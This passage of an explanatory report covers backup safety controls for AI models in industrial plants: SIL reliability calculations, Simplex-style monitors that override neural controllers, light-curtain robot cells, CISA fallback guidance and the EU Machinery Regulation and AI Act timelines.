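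If difficult cases are urgent, the plant needs the network link most when those cases arise, and it is still exposed to the local model's confident mistakes. A new version of the local model can shift its confidence scores, so engineers have to reset the threshold for escalation. A provider's change to the hosted model can also alter results on the hardest cases. Escalated cases leave the site, which may defeat the purpose of a local model installed to protect a company's data.

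Engineers can check much of this before installation by running both models on the same labelled cases, including many rare faults. They can then calculate the total error at several confidence thresholds and compare it with the error from escalating the same number of cases at random. If selecting cases by confidence does not reduce the error more than random selection, the plant should use one model for everything or find another way to identify difficult cases.

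## Backup controls that do not depend on the AI model

Escalation doesn't help when a local model is confidently wrong, and hosted models make mistakes too. If a mistake could injure somebody, the plant needs protection that works whatever the model answers, as safety engineers and government agencies argue. Such protection works well where a simple sensor can detect the danger, but less well where only a model can recognise it.

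### How reliable a safety function has to be

Functional safety work has four basic steps. For a robot cell, they might go like this:

1. Identify the hazard. The arm could strike a person who walks into the cell.
2. Define a safe state. The arm is stationary and its motors have no power.
3. Assign a safety function. When a person crosses the boundary, a device stops the arm within half a second.
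4. Show that the function works often enough for the danger involved.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design first, then add protective devices, and finally warn users. For example, a robot too weak to hurt anyone may not need a device to stop it.

For the fourth step, IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the limits that the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists for functions needed at most once a year.

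| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to just under 10% | 1 failure in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to just under 1% | 1 failure in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 1 failure in 1,000 |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by scoring the hazard. *IEC 62061*, a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz to the machinery standard of the same name, gives an example. Exposure to the hazard scores 4, the probability of a dangerous event 5 and the difficulty of avoiding harm 5, for a total of 14. For that total and a severity score of 3, the standard's table requires SIL 3.

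### What a 1 per cent miss rate would mean

A detector that misses 1 per cent of hazards is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Model A in the earlier inspection example misses 1 per cent of defects, so a good vision model might seem reliable enough for a modest safety function.

But the limits in the table apply only to rare events. If people enter a robot cell 20 times a day, a 1 per cent miss rate means 73 misses a year. For functions that act more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The detector's rate would be:

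20 entries × 1% ÷ 24 hours = about 0.008 misses an hour

That is more than 800 times the SIL 1 limit. To meet it, the detector could miss at most about one entry in 83,000. This conversion is rough because the hourly figures mainly cover equipment failures, not recognition errors. According to Schneider Electric, engineers have to add up the failure rates of every part of a safety function, so the detector's own rate must be below the limit.

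Even for rare hazards, a good test score doesn't prove compliance with a safety integrity level (SIL). The automation company ABB says proving a SIL takes far more than numbers, because the hardware's structure and the way engineers developed the system also count.

The rules on structure depend on a device's safe failure fraction, which is the share of its failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. If 50 out of 100 failures of a small computer leave the machine safe, 35 are dangerous but detected by the computer, and 15 are dangerous and undetected, the fraction is 85 per cent. A poster by the instrument maker PR electronics summarises the limits, which are stricter for complex devices, such as anything with a microprocessor. A single complex device with a fraction between 60 and 90 per cent can support SIL 1 at most, however well its AI model does in tests. Two such devices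 that can each stop the machine could support SIL 2.

The rules on development deal with systematic faults, which produce the same failure every time the same conditions occur. Many of a vision model's misses are probably systematic. If the model doesn't recognise a person in a reflective apron, it may miss that person every time they enter, even though its average miss rate is 1 per cent.

Establishing an average miss rate also takes a lot of evidence. As in the inspection audit, ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 test entries without a miss. Three thousand video frames of one person in the same overalls would not be enough, because the frames are nearly identical.

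According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), design, testing and formal verification can't guarantee that a system with a learned component will behave only in ways its engineers anticipated. The paper recommends adding a safeguard that operates while the machine is running.

### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

The usual design for such a safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller, which engineers can verify, can bring the machine to safety. A monitor measures the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the machine.

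Take a driverless cart that follows a route chosen by a neural network. The monitor reads a laser scanner and applies the brakes if an obstacle comes too close:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1.4 metres to stop, 0.4 during the delay and 1.0 while braking. The monitor has to brake before an obstacle is within 1.4 metres, regardless of the network's output.

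If the floor may be oily and engineers can guarantee only half that braking rate, the distance rises to 2.4 metres and the cart stops more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the less engineers can prove about the backup controller, the less freedom they can give the complex one. Its design for mobile robots switches between several backup controllers as conditions change, which gives the complex controller more freedom. The design kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

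A neural network, its monitor and a simple backup controller can all run on one small computer. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the neural network under Linux on one part of a chip and the monitor and backup controller on another. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated sections, kept the two parts separate. They tested the design on an upright pendulum and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner.

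For the pendulum, the monitor used a calculated set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller could still restore balance. For the rover, it used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and how close it gets to nearby obstacles. The monitor can also take over when the network's output is late, which can happen because AI software usually aims for a short average time, not a guaranteed maximum. Nesti and colleagues found that the backup prevented faults caused by the network.

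They also note that switching repeatedly between controllers can make a machine unstable, and that passing data between the two parts of the chip adds delay. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the safe controller may sacrifice performance. If both controllers share a chip, a hardware fault or power cut could disable them at once. The machine therefore needs a way to reach a safe state without power, such as a brake that a spring closes when the current stops.

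A second copy of the same model is a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicates can share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead. *GURU* reports similar experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults present in every identical copy. A local model and a hosted model trained on the same pictures could also make the same mistakes.

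### A robot cell with a camera and a light curtain

Suppose a camera model monitors the floor around a robot and slows the arm to a quarter of its speed when it detects a person. A certified light curtain, a row of light beams between two posts, stands closer to the robot. If anything breaks a beam, a separate safety circuit stops the robot, regardless of the camera model's output.

The distance between the curtain and the robot depends on how long the robot takes to stop. If it takes half a second to stop from full speed and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a common design figure, the person covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops. Engineers add some distance because a hand can reach through the curtain before it breaks a beam.

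Designers have to calculate the distance between the light curtain and the robot for a robot at full speed. If a slowed robot stops in a quarter of a second, a designer short of space might move the curtain to 0.4 metres, assuming the camera will already have slowed the arm. The camera model would then be part of the safety function, and a person it missed could reach the arm while it was still moving.

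With the curtain at the full distance, the cell can cope with all the failures below.

| Failure | Effect on the robot's speed | What protects the person |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a person | Stays at full speed | The curtain stops the robot |
| The model freezes | Slows after a time limit | The curtain stops the robot |
| The link to a hosted model fails | Slows after a time limit | The curtain stops the robot |
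| The camera repeats an old picture | Slows if the controller checks the picture's age | The curtain stops the robot |
| Part of the curtain fails | Robot stops | The curtain's own fault detection |

The time limit works only if the controller treats a missing answer as a warning. If answers normally arrive every 100 milliseconds, the controller could slow the robot after 300 milliseconds without one. Each answer should also include the time the picture was taken. Otherwise, a frozen camera could keep sending the same picture of an empty floor, and the model would keep producing answers on schedule indicating that nobody was there.

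The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, and that protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. If a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the machine's moving parts must stop or be unable to start. An emergency stop button counts only as a backup to these devices, since somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

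The risk of injury in this cell depends on the curtain, not on whether the camera model runs locally or in the cloud. During a long outage, a supervisor could keep production going by switching off the camera function and running the robot at full speed until the link returns, because the curtain's distance already allows for that speed.

### Guidance on safety decisions and fallback

In December 2025, CISA advised against using language models for safety decisions, but that advice still leaves them a supporting role. If a technician asks a maintenance assistant whether a pipe is still under pressure, the assistant can point to the right page of the manual, but the decision to open the pipe should depend on a pressure gauge and the plant's isolation procedure.

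The advice specifically mentions language models, but in the same passage the guidance warns that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. That warning also covers small vision models, even though they can't make up text.

CISA also tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when a model's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. It leaves the numbers to each plant. An inspection line might return to manual checks if the model catches fewer than 98 of 100 known defective parts in a weekly test. The robot's controller might stop using the camera model after three late outputs in a minute. Operators should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI system's possible failures and ways to bypass or replace it.

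Because the guidance is voluntary, a plant that wants a supplier to follow it has to put the requirements in the contract.

### Standards and EU law

International standards for AI in safety functions are still incomplete. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for products.

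A three-part successor, TS 22440, should go further. The first part covers requirements, according to the project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. The second provides guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The third will contain examples, and ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence*, shows it as a committee draft whose voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

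Until July 2026, a machine with an AI safety component was subject to two sets of EU technical rules, one in the Machinery Regulation and the other in the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act, so the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead.

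| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for listed uses, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in other regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

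Lawmakers postponed the duties for listed uses, originally due in August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A utility and a machine builder will therefore have different deadlines, even if they use the same model.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, stresses that the high-risk requirements for machinery still exist but have moved. How well they protect workers will depend on what the Commission writes. Harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, but the regulation's general safety requirements will still apply from January 2027.

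The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety function. The AI system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only improve performance or check quality for reasons unrelated to safety don't qualify. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, from the trade body IoT M2M Council, concludes that local vibration analysis and anomaly detection are not automatically safety components. That seems right for a model that only schedules repairs.

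The robot's camera is harder to classify because a supplier could sell it either to improve performance, by avoiding abrupt stops, or to protect workers. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects safety. If the plant moves the curtain closer because of the camera, it is relying on the camera for safety, however the supplier markets it.

According to a European Parliament summary, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The wording does not make it entirely clear whether this includes models that stay fixed after installation. For models that keep learning on the device, the Regulation forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard. It also requires manufacturers to provide for recording safety decisions. These duties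 are in addition to those in the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Hazards without a simple sensor

A light curtain works because a person has to cross a known line to reach the robot, but an autonomous harvester has no such line. Its laser scanner picks up tall wheat in every direction, so it can't easily distinguish a person lying in the crop. The operator can keep people out of the field or limit the machine to a very low speed. If neither is practical, an AI model may have to be part of the safety function, and the manufacturer has to prove that the model is reliable enough.

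Products can also injure customers long after they leave the factory. A maker of gas cylinders can pressure-test every cylinder, which would catch many of the bad welds that a vision model missed. But a car's suspension arm with a small internal flaw may pass a simple load test and break a year later. If no independent test can find the flaw, the inspection model's miss rate directly affects safety, and so does any increase in that rate from compression or drift.

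### Needless stops and bypassing

Backup controls can also stop a machine when nobody is in danger. If people interrupt the light curtain 20 times a day and each restart takes two minutes, the cell loses 40 minutes a day. If downtime costs $600 an hour, that is $400 a day. Staff under pressure to meet a target may wire around the curtain, which leaves the camera model as the cell's only safeguard. The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices that aren't easy to bypass, but a determined electrician can still bypass most of them.

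An AI model can help here without taking over the safety function. If it detects someone approaching on camera, it could switch on a warning light so that the person stops before breaking a beam. If the model misses the person, the only result is another stop. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

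Letting the model switch the curtain off is riskier. Some cells briefly disable certain beams to let a pallet pass, which engineers call muting. If an AI model identifies the pallets, it could mistake a crouching person for one and let them reach the robot. In that role the model would be part of the safety function, so muting should depend on simpler sensors unless the manufacturer can certify the model.

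### Backups that nobody tests

A backup can fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing on most days. In February 2026, a control fault kept the generators at a Microsoft data centre from taking over after a transformer failed. For a safety device that rarely has to act, engineers estimate the average probability of failure as:

probability of failing when needed ≈ λT ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the device can't detect itself and T is the time between tests. Suppose λ is one failure per million hours. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.4 per cent, which is within the SIL 2 band. If nobody tests the device for ten years, the average rises to about 4.4 per cent, which is only SIL 1. The device is the same, but an undetected fault has had ten times as long to develop.

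The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable users to test safety functions where applicable. For the robot cell, a complete test means breaking a beam of the light curtain while the arm is moving at full speed and measuring how long the arm takes to stop. Checking only the curtain's indicator light wouldn't reveal a worn brake.
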